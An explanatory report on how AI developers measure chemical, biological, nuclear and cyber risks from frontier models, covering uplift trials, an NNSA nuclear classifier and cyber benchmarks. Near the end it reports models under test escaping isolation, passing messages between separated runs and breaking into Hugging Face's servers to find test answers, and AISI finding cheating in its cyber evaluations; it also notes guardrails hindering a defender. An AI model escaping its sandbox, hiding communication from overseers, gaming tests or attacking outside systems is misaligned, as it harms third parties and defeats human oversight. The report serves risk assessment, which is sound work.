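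Anthropic later tested people with more training, in a trial of 33 biologists at PhD level described in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Those with AI models scored 0.64 out of 1 on their plans, against 0.37 for those with only the internet, and this time the difference was significant. Even the best plans were not fully workable. OpenAI's 2024 study also showed larger gains for experts than for students, which fits the idea that people who can recognise a bad answer benefit more from a model.

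*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared beginners with and without AI on problem-solving instead of attack plans. It gave 57 beginners questions and computer tasks from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use several models at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, beginners with only the internet scored 5.1%, while beginners with AI scored 27.7%, above the expert average of 22.2%. Zhang and colleagues describe the AI group as 4.16 times more accurate across all eight sets, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The AI group's accuracy was roughly three and a half times as high, at just over 17% compared with about 5%.

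AI showed no benefit on one set, a long virology problem for which the researchers gave every beginner the key scientific paper. The internet-only group scored 58%, and the group with AI scored 53%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that supplying the paper removed the hardest part, finding the right source. If so, a good part of the uplift elsewhere may have come from quicker searching, which would still help an attacker, but in a different way from expert coaching.

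The comparison with experts also has limitations. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while beginners had ample time. Only ten beginners did the written tests, and some participants had experience in testing AI models or writing prompts for them.

Planning trials measure something that matters, because an attacker needs a plan. But a grader can judge only whether a plan looks sound, and testing whether its author could carry it out requires a laboratory.

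### The trial with 153 beginners

A few small trials, with ten participants at most, had put beginners in laboratories before 2026. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the first large trial, which the research organisation Active Site ran in Massachusetts from June to August 2025.

The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

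Participants worked alone on five tasks that together represent the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All the materials were harmless substitutes. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their own supplies from a list that included irrelevant items. The staff who judged the results didn't know which participants had used AI.

The main measure was success at all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded. AI users were an estimated 0.79 times as likely to succeed as the internet group, but the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with both a large drop in success and a rise to more than double.

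The AI group tended to do better on smaller measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The AI group also finished this task about six days earlier. For 21 of the 22 steps monitored across the laboratory tasks, a larger share of the AI group completed the step.

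Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They designed this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The upper end of the range is probably the most useful part, because it makes a very large average effect of those AI models on those tasks unlikely.

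Participants who used AI in the trial sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but they became less convinced between the second week and the eighth that the models were helping. People without AI grew more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, which makes sense for skills that are easier to copy from a video than to learn from written instructions.

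As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with newer models. OpenAI says further laboratory studies could still change its decision to treat GPT-6 Astra as highly capable in biology.

### Why good answers may not lead to good experiments

Two seemingly conflicting results involving the o3 model can both be right. It outscored 94% of expert virologists on written questions, and it was one of the models available to the 77 people who did no better than the internet group on the main measure.

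A quiz tests only one of the steps needed for a model's advice to help someone. Suppose a model gives correct advice 90% of the time when an expert describes the problem. A beginner notices the problem and describes it well enough half the time, and carries out the advice properly two times in three. The beginner will solve only 30% of problems (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.67). If a new model scored 100% on the quiz, the beginner's success rate would rise to just 33%. A model that was better at asking what the beginner could see might do far more good or harm without scoring any higher on the quiz.

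Zhang and colleagues measured some of this loss without a laboratory. Beginners using models scored 25% on a test of molecular biology, although models alone scored 49%. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have shown a model what a beginner couldn't describe.

Hands-on skill is the usual explanation for what remains, but newer evidence makes it less convincing. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND re-examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks. They looked at a step in the DNA task that required no manual skill because participants only had to choose the right components on a computer.

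The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right components, but many of them had ordered several and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 started the hands-on stage with choices that could have worked, and 12 of the group completed the task. The success rate in that stage could therefore be as high as 41%, rather than the roughly 21% implied by the earlier count.

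The 41% may overstate what beginners can do, since the people who chose correctly could also have been the most careful workers. But the reanalysis shows that bad advice from the models was part of the problem. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written prompts. This is the best reason to expect more uplift if the trial were repeated, although that is still a prediction.

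The trial was also less sensitive than its designers intended. They had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Because so few participants in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success with AI, so a null result is weak evidence against a moderate effect.

### The case that the tests overstate the danger

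Nearly every test gives the participant something a real attacker would have to find. Question-writers describe the problem clearly. Participants in the laboratory trial had a fully equipped workplace, safety training and all the materials, and worked on separate tasks, some simplified. Even then, about 94% of them failed to complete the three core tasks. A real attacker would also have to keep the project secret, fund it and join every step together.

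Experts have also overestimated how much AI helps before. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. METR says that the result led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. Based on the models' scores on written tests, they had expected the models to help more with lab work.

This argument is strong against claims based only on questions or conversations. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) used examples to argue that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. Guidance can convince a reader and still fail when a beginner tries to follow it, and the 2025 trial gives good reason to think this often happened.

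### The case that the tests understate it

The people in the trial had less time and preparation than a determined attacker could have. They had four hours of training in using AI, worked only in scheduled sessions and could not study the tasks at home. An attacker could spend months learning which questions work and use software that other people build around a model after its release. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

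An average is also a poor measure of rare successes. If a model raised a beginner's chance of completing a very difficult project from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, that tenfold uplift could matter enormously across a large population. But in two groups of 77 people, the expected number of successes would be about 0.08 without the model and 0.8 with it, so the most likely outcome is that nobody succeeds in either group.

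Some biologists think that inexperience is a poor defence against misuse. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and colleagues at SecureBio, 2026) argues that the simplest path to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial lends this view some support, because more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher or an AI model. The researchers had expected this task to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor.

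The largest gap in the evidence is that nobody appears to have published a large laboratory trial with people trained in biology. A biologist can spot a wrong answer, ask a better question and skip the months of learning to use the equipment, and the planning trials suggest that such people gain from AI. METR notes that experts are harder to recruit than beginners, success is harder to define when the work is new, and the research needs tighter oversight.

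For beginners using the models of mid-2025, the laboratory trial should count for more than any quiz score, but it should count for less with each new generation of models. The argument that the results understate how much models help now seems to me more serious than the argument that they overstate it, mainly because better models could fix the known faults in the 2025 advice.

One proposal for closing the gap, published by METR, is to run a large trial about every six months, covering several models at once, to check whether companies are still interpreting the quicker tests correctly. This would work only where a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a future finding of fivefold uplift with a doubled likelihood of an outbreak caused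 by people.

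## How are chemical, radiological and nuclear risks tested?

Developers publish much less about these three risks than about biological ones. For chemical weapons, this is mainly because companies expect biological weapons to do more damage and put most of their testing effort there. Less is published about nuclear weapons mainly because governments classify much of the information a good test would cover. Companies usually group radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, with nuclear ones.

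### Chemical weapons

OpenAI prioritizes biological tests and uses them as indicators for chemical risks too, although it commits to building safeguards against both. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) also prioritizes biology, because of the scale of harm biological weapons could cause. Unlike a chemical, a contagious disease can keep spreading from person to person after an attack.

In April 2026, Anthropic asked specialists to work through catastrophic scenarios with Claude Mythos Preview, and it set a much larger scale of harm for the biological scenarios than for the chemical ones. The biological scenarios had to be significantly worse than COVID-19, while the chemical ones had to exceed the worst known terrorist attacks, which Anthropic put at more than 3,000 casualties.

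Using biology as a stand-in works if models develop dangerous biological ability first. Suppose a model family becomes able to help beginners with known biological weapons in March and with chemical ones in September. A company that tests only biology will have protections for both in place by March. If the order is reversed, the models will be able to help with chemical weapons for six months before the company's tests give any warning.

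This matters less for the newest models because OpenAI and Anthropic already apply the stronger protections to them. According to Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026), the company treats even Claude Haiku 5.5, its small October model, as able to give significant help with known chemical or biological weapons. It is now more useful to know whether the protections stop chemical requests, which a biology score doesn't measure. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's refusals with a fixed set of adversarial prompts that covered biological, violent and cyber risks but had no separate chemical group.

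Anthropic's chemical testing is recent. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it ran no specific chemical tests on Claude Opus 4.5 and relied on monitoring. Two experts in defence against chemical weapons red-teamed Mythos Preview. Much like the biologists, they found that the model was good at pulling together published research and weaker at anything new. Anthropic also blocks some chemical weapons content that has no legitimate use.

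Three chemistry experts then tested Claude Mythos 5.1, a later model. They rated its help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts in the world could offer). Anthropic reports that two experts gave it a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0.

The chemists' median was therefore 3, compared with 2 for the biologists. Three people who disagree this much can't establish that the model is better at chemistry, but their ratings don't support the assumption that a biology result is always the higher of the two. A larger panel would cost much less than a laboratory trial and would show whether the zero was a fluke.

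All the automated tests in the Mythos 5.1 system card are biological. Anthropic tested Haiku 5.5 with automated tests only, because the model is well behind the frontier. If those tests were also all biological, nobody measured Haiku's chemical ability separately. That would probably matter little in practice, because Anthropic gave the model protections against both chemical and biological weapons.

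xAI publishes an actual chemistry score. With its safeguards removed, Grok 4 Fast answered 77.5% of the chemistry questions correctly in WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to weapons. It scored 85.2% on the biology questions. The two sets differ in content and difficulty, so the gap doesn't show that the model is worse at chemistry. xAI gives no expert baseline beside the score and cautions that a high score doesn't necessarily mean more risk.

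Google's approach comes closer to measuring uplift. For the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), experts wrote detailed attack scenarios and divided them into stages. For each stage, they summarised what someone could find using only the internet, then tried to get something better from the model. In the chemical scenarios, the model mostly saved time by summarising public information, and its answers lacked the detail an attacker would need.

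Outside testers who examined chemical and biological risks together similarly found that Gemini 3 Pro could save time for people with technical training, but gave others little help and sometimes made them do worse. Google publishes only short descriptions of these findings, so readers can't see how many scenarios the experts tried or how much they disagreed.

### Why nuclear tests need a government

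A nuclear quiz about the steps that physics textbooks leave out would be more relevant than one written from the textbooks, whose answers are already in every university library. But secrecy makes every stage of such a test harder.

Writing the questions is risky because a well-chosen question reveals which facts matter. Only someone with a security clearance can know whether an answer is right. The model has to run on a secure government computer because a correct answer might be secret. The results are also sensitive, since a list of what the model got right would help someone identify the secrets.

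The company therefore learns very little from its own model's test. It gets an overall score but doesn't see the individual answers, so it doesn't know what to fix in the model.

Secrecy also weakens tests that use only public information. Google's experts found that Gemini 3 Pro's nuclear answers were generally accurate and actionable but added little to what was already on the web. A grader without a security clearance would struggle to recognise a correct secret detail and might mark it as a mistake. The finding is therefore less reassuring about anything the model might work out for itself than about public information it repeats.

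OpenAI's framework reflects the same difficulty. Under it, OpenAI would strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the US government if a model could meaningfully help someone develop or gain access to a nuclear threat undetected.

### Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration

The best-documented attempt to solve the problem is Anthropic's partnership with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons and works to stop others from getting them. Anthropic dates the formal partnership to February 2024. Testing seems to have started that April, when, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the agency began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet.

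Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The agency's staff tested whether people could misuse the model, for example to develop weapons. They later moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot due to run until February 2025.

Under the arrangement, the agency gives Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance. Anthropic runs no nuclear or radiological tests of its own and doesn't publish the agency's results, so the public knows that specialists tested Claude but not how well it did. Anthropic can use the guidance to improve its protections but, like the public, can't check how the agency scored the tests.

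The partnership produced one published set of figures. They are for a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into concerning and harmless, much as a spam filter sorts email. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported the classifier's announcement on 21 August 2025. After a year of red teaming, the agency had written a list of warning signs that separate possible weapons work from ordinary talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a level of secrecy that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it and use it to build the classifier.

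The agency couldn't share its secrets and Anthropic didn't want to hand over its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts. They used more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, the agency checked the labels, and Anthropic made corrections before they repeated the process.

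Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the nuclear weapons prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures measure the classifier's accuracy, not how much Claude could help someone build a weapon.

The three percentages also imply that about 73% of the test prompts were concerning, because every error was a missed weapons prompt and the overall error rate was 3.8%. That leaves only about 80 harmless prompts out of 300. With no false alarms on 80 prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 4%, at 95% confidence.

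In real use, by contrast, harmless conversations far outnumber concerning ones. If 50 of 100,000 conversations about nuclear subjects were concerning, the classifier would catch about 47. If it also flagged 1% of the harmless ones, staff would get about 1,000 false alarms, or more than 20 for each real case it caught.

The classifier raised some false alarms once Anthropic began using it on a share of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about current affairs. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red team, whose members didn't know it was running. Anthropic described the classifier's performance in real use as good but gave no error rates with the announcement.

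Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, called Anthropic's promise "security theater". Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, argued that a model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier has nothing to protect if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

The objection is strong against any suggestion that the classifier is stopping users from getting a working bomb design. It is weaker against using the classifier as a monitor, because someone who spends weeks asking about weapons may be worth noticing even if every answer is useless. A model can also save someone time by bringing public information together, as Google's experts found in the radiological scenarios. We can't tell from the published figures how much this matters, because the government still holds the evidence about Claude's nuclear ability.

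### What governments and other companies have done since

The US Department of Energy leads the American government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk, according to its *AI* page. As of early December 2026, though, no developer other than Anthropic appears to have published a nuclear classifier built with the agency, or its own results from the agency's tests. Anthropic had planned to share its method through the Frontier Model Forum so that other companies could copy it.

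Limited computing infrastructure has prevented the agency from evaluating models quickly for nuclear threats, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure*. The fund, which pays for upgrades to US government technology, approved $28.4 million for an investment starting in December 2025. That money also has to cover wildfire monitoring and software for radiological emergencies.

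Other classified AI projects have different purposes but can be mistaken for nuclear risk tests. In August 2025, the NNSA (2025) announced that OpenAI's models were running on a supercomputer on a classified network at Los Alamos National Laboratory to speed up national security research. A June 2026 executive order, published in the Federal Register, set up classified benchmarking of AI models' cyber abilities.

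In early 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over military uses of Claude. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, quoted an agency spokesperson as saying that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic. Neither side appears to have announced what happened to the partnership's nuclear testing. A company that depends on one government agency for a test can lose the test for reasons unrelated to the model.

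Google hired outside testers to assess radiological and nuclear risk. They rated Gemini 3 Pro's potential for misuse as "moderate", the second-lowest of four levels, which run from minimal to catastrophic. They judged that its answers weren't complete or actionable enough to provide significant uplift. xAI wrote only that its assessment of nuclear and radiological risk hadn't changed since Grok 4. It tested whether the model refuses requests to create such weapons, but reported only one combined result for these requests and those involving many other crimes.

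The table shows what the four companies have made public. Google's and xAI's entries come from 2025 documents, and both companies have released newer models since.

| Company | Chemical | Radiological and nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Publishes expert ratings; its automated tests are biological | Government tests, results unpublished; accuracy figures for the classifier only |
| Google | Publishes quiz scores and short red-teaming findings | Publishes short red-teaming findings and an outside rating |
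| OpenAI | Uses biological results as the indicator | Names it as a research area; sets no threshold |
| xAI | Publishes a quiz score | Names it only, apart from the pooled refusal test |

### Are materials a bigger barrier than knowledge?

Some people think the missing nuclear tests matter little, because the main obstacle to building a bomb is getting the material. Making uranium or plutonium suitable for a weapon takes large, expensive facilities that are hard to hide, and governments guard existing stocks, so a chatbot can't provide the material or the means to make it. This is partly why OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear risk, and it is a good reason to worry less about a lone beginner building a nuclear weapon than a biological one.

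The argument is weaker for radiological and chemical weapons. Hospitals and factories use radioactive sources, so they are more widespread than weapons-grade uranium, although an attack with them would probably kill far fewer people than a nuclear explosion. Many of the chemicals that treaties control also have ordinary industrial uses. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, made the nerve agent sarin without state support and killed more than a dozen people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The group had money and trained chemists, but the death toll was still far below the scale Anthropic tests for. Better advice might have made the attack deadlier, which is the case for testing models directly on chemical weapons.

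Scarce material lowers the risk from nuclear weapons, but even there knowledge still matters. Suppose a group has a 1 in 10,000 chance of obtaining the material and, if it does, a 1 in 10 chance of knowing how to use it. The combined chance is 1 in 100,000. If a model raises the second figure to 1 in 2, the combined chance becomes 1 in 20,000. That is still small, but it is five times as high, and a nuclear attack would be terrible enough for the increase to matter.

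Knowledge can also help someone get past the physical barriers. OpenAI's definition of nuclear risk includes help with gaining access to a nuclear threat undetected, as well as help with building one, so a test with only physics questions would miss part of that risk.

The materials argument is weakest for governments that already have nuclear facilities. They employ their own scientists, so a model might add little, but it could still save a small programme years of work. Google's threshold covers attackers with low to medium resources, so its reassuring results don't apply to these governments. Anthropic's 2025 threshold for state weapons programmes covered them, but the company dropped nuclear weapons from its list in 2026.

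## How are cyberattack abilities measured?

Testers give a model a computer, a target and a goal, then check whether it breaks in. These tests can resemble a real attack much more closely than a biology quiz resembles making a real weapon, because a cyberattack doesn't require uranium or laboratory skills. This realism also makes the tests riskier to run. In July 2026, models under test attacked systems belonging to people not involved in the tests.

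Developers use four kinds of test, from the most artificial to the most realistic:

- security puzzles, in which someone has planted a flaw for the model to find
- known flaws in real software, which the model must turn into a working attack
- simulated company networks, in which the model must complete a whole break-in
- supervised searches for zero-days, meaning flaws unknown to those who could fix them, in software that people use today.

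As models master the easier tests, developers drop those tests and rely on harder ones. One example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026 and has since followed with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI and Irregular, a security firm it works with, both published detailed results for GPT-6 Astra.

Most cyber tests measure what a model can do alone rather than how much it helps a person. OpenAI notes that most AI-assisted searches for security flaws still involve a human researcher, who supplies ideas and steers the model away from dead ends. A skilled attacker working with a model might therefore achieve more than the model did in testing.

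### Puzzles and known flaws

The classic test is a "capture the flag" puzzle. Testers hide a short piece of text, the flag, behind a program with a deliberate weakness, and the model passes if it retrieves the flag. A computer can mark the result instantly, so testers can run hundreds of puzzles cheaply.

OpenAI used an internal set of these puzzles, along with CVE-Bench, a benchmark of published flaws in web applications, to judge whether models had reached the lower of its two cyber thresholds. It retired both when it tested Astra because they were saturated, meaning that models scored too high to be told apart. Puzzles also leave out much of a real attacker's work. Someone looking for flaws in a real browser has to decide where to look and when to give up, without knowing, as a puzzle player does, that a flaw exists and was meant to be findable.

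One of the replacements is ExploitBench, which uses 41 already-fixed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model gets the faulty software, a short description and the fix, and has to build a working attack. An automatic grader checks for 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses.

The model gets five attempts at each flaw. If any attempt reaches the final milestone, the model earns full credit for that flaw. Otherwise, its credit is the share of milestones it reached across the five attempts. Its final score is the average over all 41 flaws. Suppose a model completes the attack on 20 flaws and reaches half the milestones on each of the other 21. It scores about 74%, although it completed the attack on only 49% of the flaws.

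Counting the best of five attempts also raises scores. A model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt would succeed at least once on about two-thirds of the flaws (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). This scoring is reasonable in a test of danger, since an attacker can often try again, but a high score doesn't show that the model succeeds reliably.

Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. OpenAI suspected that the model had already seen some of these flaws in training, so it built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI reports that Astra completed attacks on the newer set much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while writing far less text. Astra also found and used two zero-days outside the test set, which OpenAI began reporting to the software's maintainers.

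A commentary on the release, noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 39% on the newer set. If that figure is right, contamination may not explain the whole drop from 100%. OpenAI describes the newer results as rates of complete attacks, which may not count the best of five attempts, and the newer flaws may be harder.

ExploitGym, another of the replacements, gives no credit for partial progress. Willison (2026) attributes it to researchers at four institutions, including UC Berkeley and the Max Planck Institute. The version OpenAI used for Astra has 869 challenges. The model passes a challenge only if it takes control of the target and a second AI model confirms that it used the intended flaw. A model that completes the attack on 20 of 41 flaws scores 49%, however close it comes on the rest.

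The second check matters because models often find a way to pass without doing the task. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Grading can also be unreliable. When OpenAI used SEC-bench Pro, which tests whether a model can find flaws, it found that the public grader didn't reliably identify which flaw the model had discovered, so it added an AI auditor to check.

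Even new benchmarks can quickly become too easy for the latest models. OpenAI introduced SRE-Bench alongside Astra to test whether a model can work out how a program behaves without seeing its source code. The benchmark's 19 underlying programs are private, so contamination should be a small problem. With four attempts at each of the 262 challenges, Sol solved 68.7% and Astra solved 99.2%, which leaves about two unsolved challenges for measuring the next model.

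### Simulated company networks

Exploiting one flaw is rarely enough for a real intruder, who has to get into a network, find their way around it, gain more access and reach something valuable. To measure how well a model can carry out all these steps, testers have it attack a cyber range, a simulated network that experts build for this purpose.

AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network with about 20 machines. The full attack takes 32 steps, and according to The Decoder, AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours for it. A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial control system.

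Models went from failing these ranges to completing them within a few months in 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first to finish The Last Ones. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second, finishing it in 2 of 10 attempts, and that no model had yet completed Cooling Tower. By mid-May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). GPT-5.6 Sol later took the lead on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5.

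Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can complete an attack but too few to rank similar models. Succeeding in 2 of 10 attempts is compatible with a true success rate from about 3% to 56%, and succeeding in 6 of 10 with a rate from 26% to 88%. AISI also used 95 narrower tasks, and the leading models scored similarly on the expert-level ones. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of these and Mythos Preview 68.6%, while GPT-5.4 passed 52.4%.

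A failure can also be misleading. The earlier version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network on Cooling Tower and never reached the industrial equipment, so AISI couldn't conclude that the model was bad at attacking such equipment. Results also depend on the computing budget. AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and they were still making progress at the limit, so an attacker with more time and money might get further.

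The ranges are too easy in one important respect. AISI says they currently lack active defenders and defensive software, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. Completing a range is good evidence that a model could threaten a small company with nobody watching its network, but much weaker evidence that it could threaten a bank with a security team on duty all night.

### Searches for unknown flaws

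For the most realistic tests, OpenAI had Astra attack current software without a known flaw to start from. OpenAI's experts chose a widely used browser and an operating system, both "hardened", meaning their makers had added extra layers of protection. Astra received the source code, common research tools, access to the web and a goal. It could also direct up to 64 copies of itself in parallel.

The experts supervised for safety and checked the results. OpenAI didn't allow them to offer ideas or steer the research, because it wanted to know what the model could do without expert help.

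Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Against the operating system, it found several previously unknown flaws and, within 12 hours, used one to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. OpenAI's account includes no comparison with human researchers, so it is hard to say how fast this was.

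A separate internal test, Sandbox Bench, used 22 targets modelled on software inside OpenAI's systems. Astra succeeded against ten and Sol against one. OpenAI built the test partly to learn where to strengthen its defences, which is unusual for a test of dangerous abilities.

Irregular's tests covered more targets. Its FrontierCyber suite uses real, current software and hardware and sets a goal without planting a flaw. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), against 34 (15%) for Sol. Some challenges allow a known flaw in a realistic setup, so this doesn't mean that Astra found 86 zero-days. It did find several, including flaws in a widely used database and an up-to-date phone. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* breaks the results down further:

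| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite (seven challenges) | None solved | None solved |
| Multi-stage attacks, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks: attacking simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
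| Short tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |

Irregular sorted the FrontierCyber challenges by predicted difficulty, but the predictions don't seem to have been very accurate, since both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. The score of zero on Elite challenges also needs careful interpretation, because there are only seven of them. A model with a one-in-three chance of solving each would still fail all seven about 6% of the time.

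Evasion barely improved between the two models, while almost everything else improved. AISI's ranges have no defenders, so neither set of results gives much reason to think models have become better at staying hidden. I would give this more weight than another perfect score for finding flaws, because many organisations rely on catching intruders after they get in.

### Did Astra beat hardened targets?

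OpenAI reports that Astra broke into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, while Irregular reports no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Both reports can be true, but they give different impressions of the same model.

The word "hardened" is probably part of the explanation. For the browser test, Irregular's testers switched off the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a web page's code away from the rest of the computer. To take over an ordinary browser, Astra's attack would also have had to get past that barrier, as it did in OpenAI's trial. OpenAI also put a great deal of effort into just two targets, with web access and many copies of the model working together, while Irregular had 226 challenges to cover and ran them without public internet access.

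OpenAI's successes are better evidence than Irregular's failures of whether Astra can defeat a well-protected target at all, because one success shows that it can, even if other attempts fail. Irregular's results are more useful for judging how often Astra succeeds, and they suggest that it does not yet do so routinely.

OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached its highest cyber threshold, but that threshold refers to "many" hardened systems and OpenAI has described only two. The operating-system attack also began from an existing user account, so an outsider would first have needed another way in. OpenAI is withholding the product names while the makers fix the flaws, which is sensible but prevents anyone else from judging how well protected the targets were. The published evidence is stronger on whether the ability exists than on how widely it applies. It was still safer to risk overrating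 the model than underrating it, particularly after what had happened in July.

### Defenders need the same ability

After OpenAI's expert-supervised trials, Astra wrote reports on the flaws it had found and proposed fixes. OpenAI sent the findings, which had counted as evidence of danger, to the software's maintainers, who needed them to protect their users. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI argues such models could help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do and repair them at machine speed.

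Restrictions can also hurt defenders. Hugging Face tried to use an AI lab's model to defend itself during the July intrusion, but Fortune (2026) reported that the model's guardrails interfered. The company used an open model from Z.ai, a Chinese developer, instead. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere".

A defender under attack may ask much the same questions as the attacker, which is a serious objection to judging a safeguard only by how many harmful requests it blocks. But the order in which people get access matters, so the objection doesn't mean everyone should get the strongest model at once.

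Suppose a software company uses a restricted model to find 100 flaws in its product, and attackers get an equally capable, freely downloadable model four months later. If the company fixes ten flaws a week, it finishes with about seven weeks to spare. If it fixes four a week, 32 flaws remain when attackers get their model. Customers who haven't installed the updates are exposed either way.

AISI found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. The gap was wider on simulated networks than on short tasks. AISI cautions that the finding doesn't predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

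Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only selected testers would get the most advanced features at first. OpenAI expected its safeguards to hinder legitimate users more than it ultimately wants. Fortune (2026) reported that the company sees defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. Its case for defensive use may still be right, but that financial interest is a reason to want evidence from people who aren't selling the product.

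A score such as 86 out of 226 can't show whether a model will do more good or harm. That depends on who gets access first, how quickly maintainers fix the vulnerabilities it finds and how many people install the fixes, none of which the tests measure.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym on several models with reduced safeguards, in computing environments meant to keep them off the internet. The models got around the isolation, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They also passed messages between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for answers to the test. An unreleased research model did most of this, with GPT-5.6 Sol playing a smaller part.

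The models ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face shut them out after two days and reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's security staff noticed unusual activity on their own systems on 19 July and linked it to the break-in the next day.

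OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. But according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026), OpenAI later found more affected organisations than it had first reported, including customers of AI hosting services other than Hugging Face.

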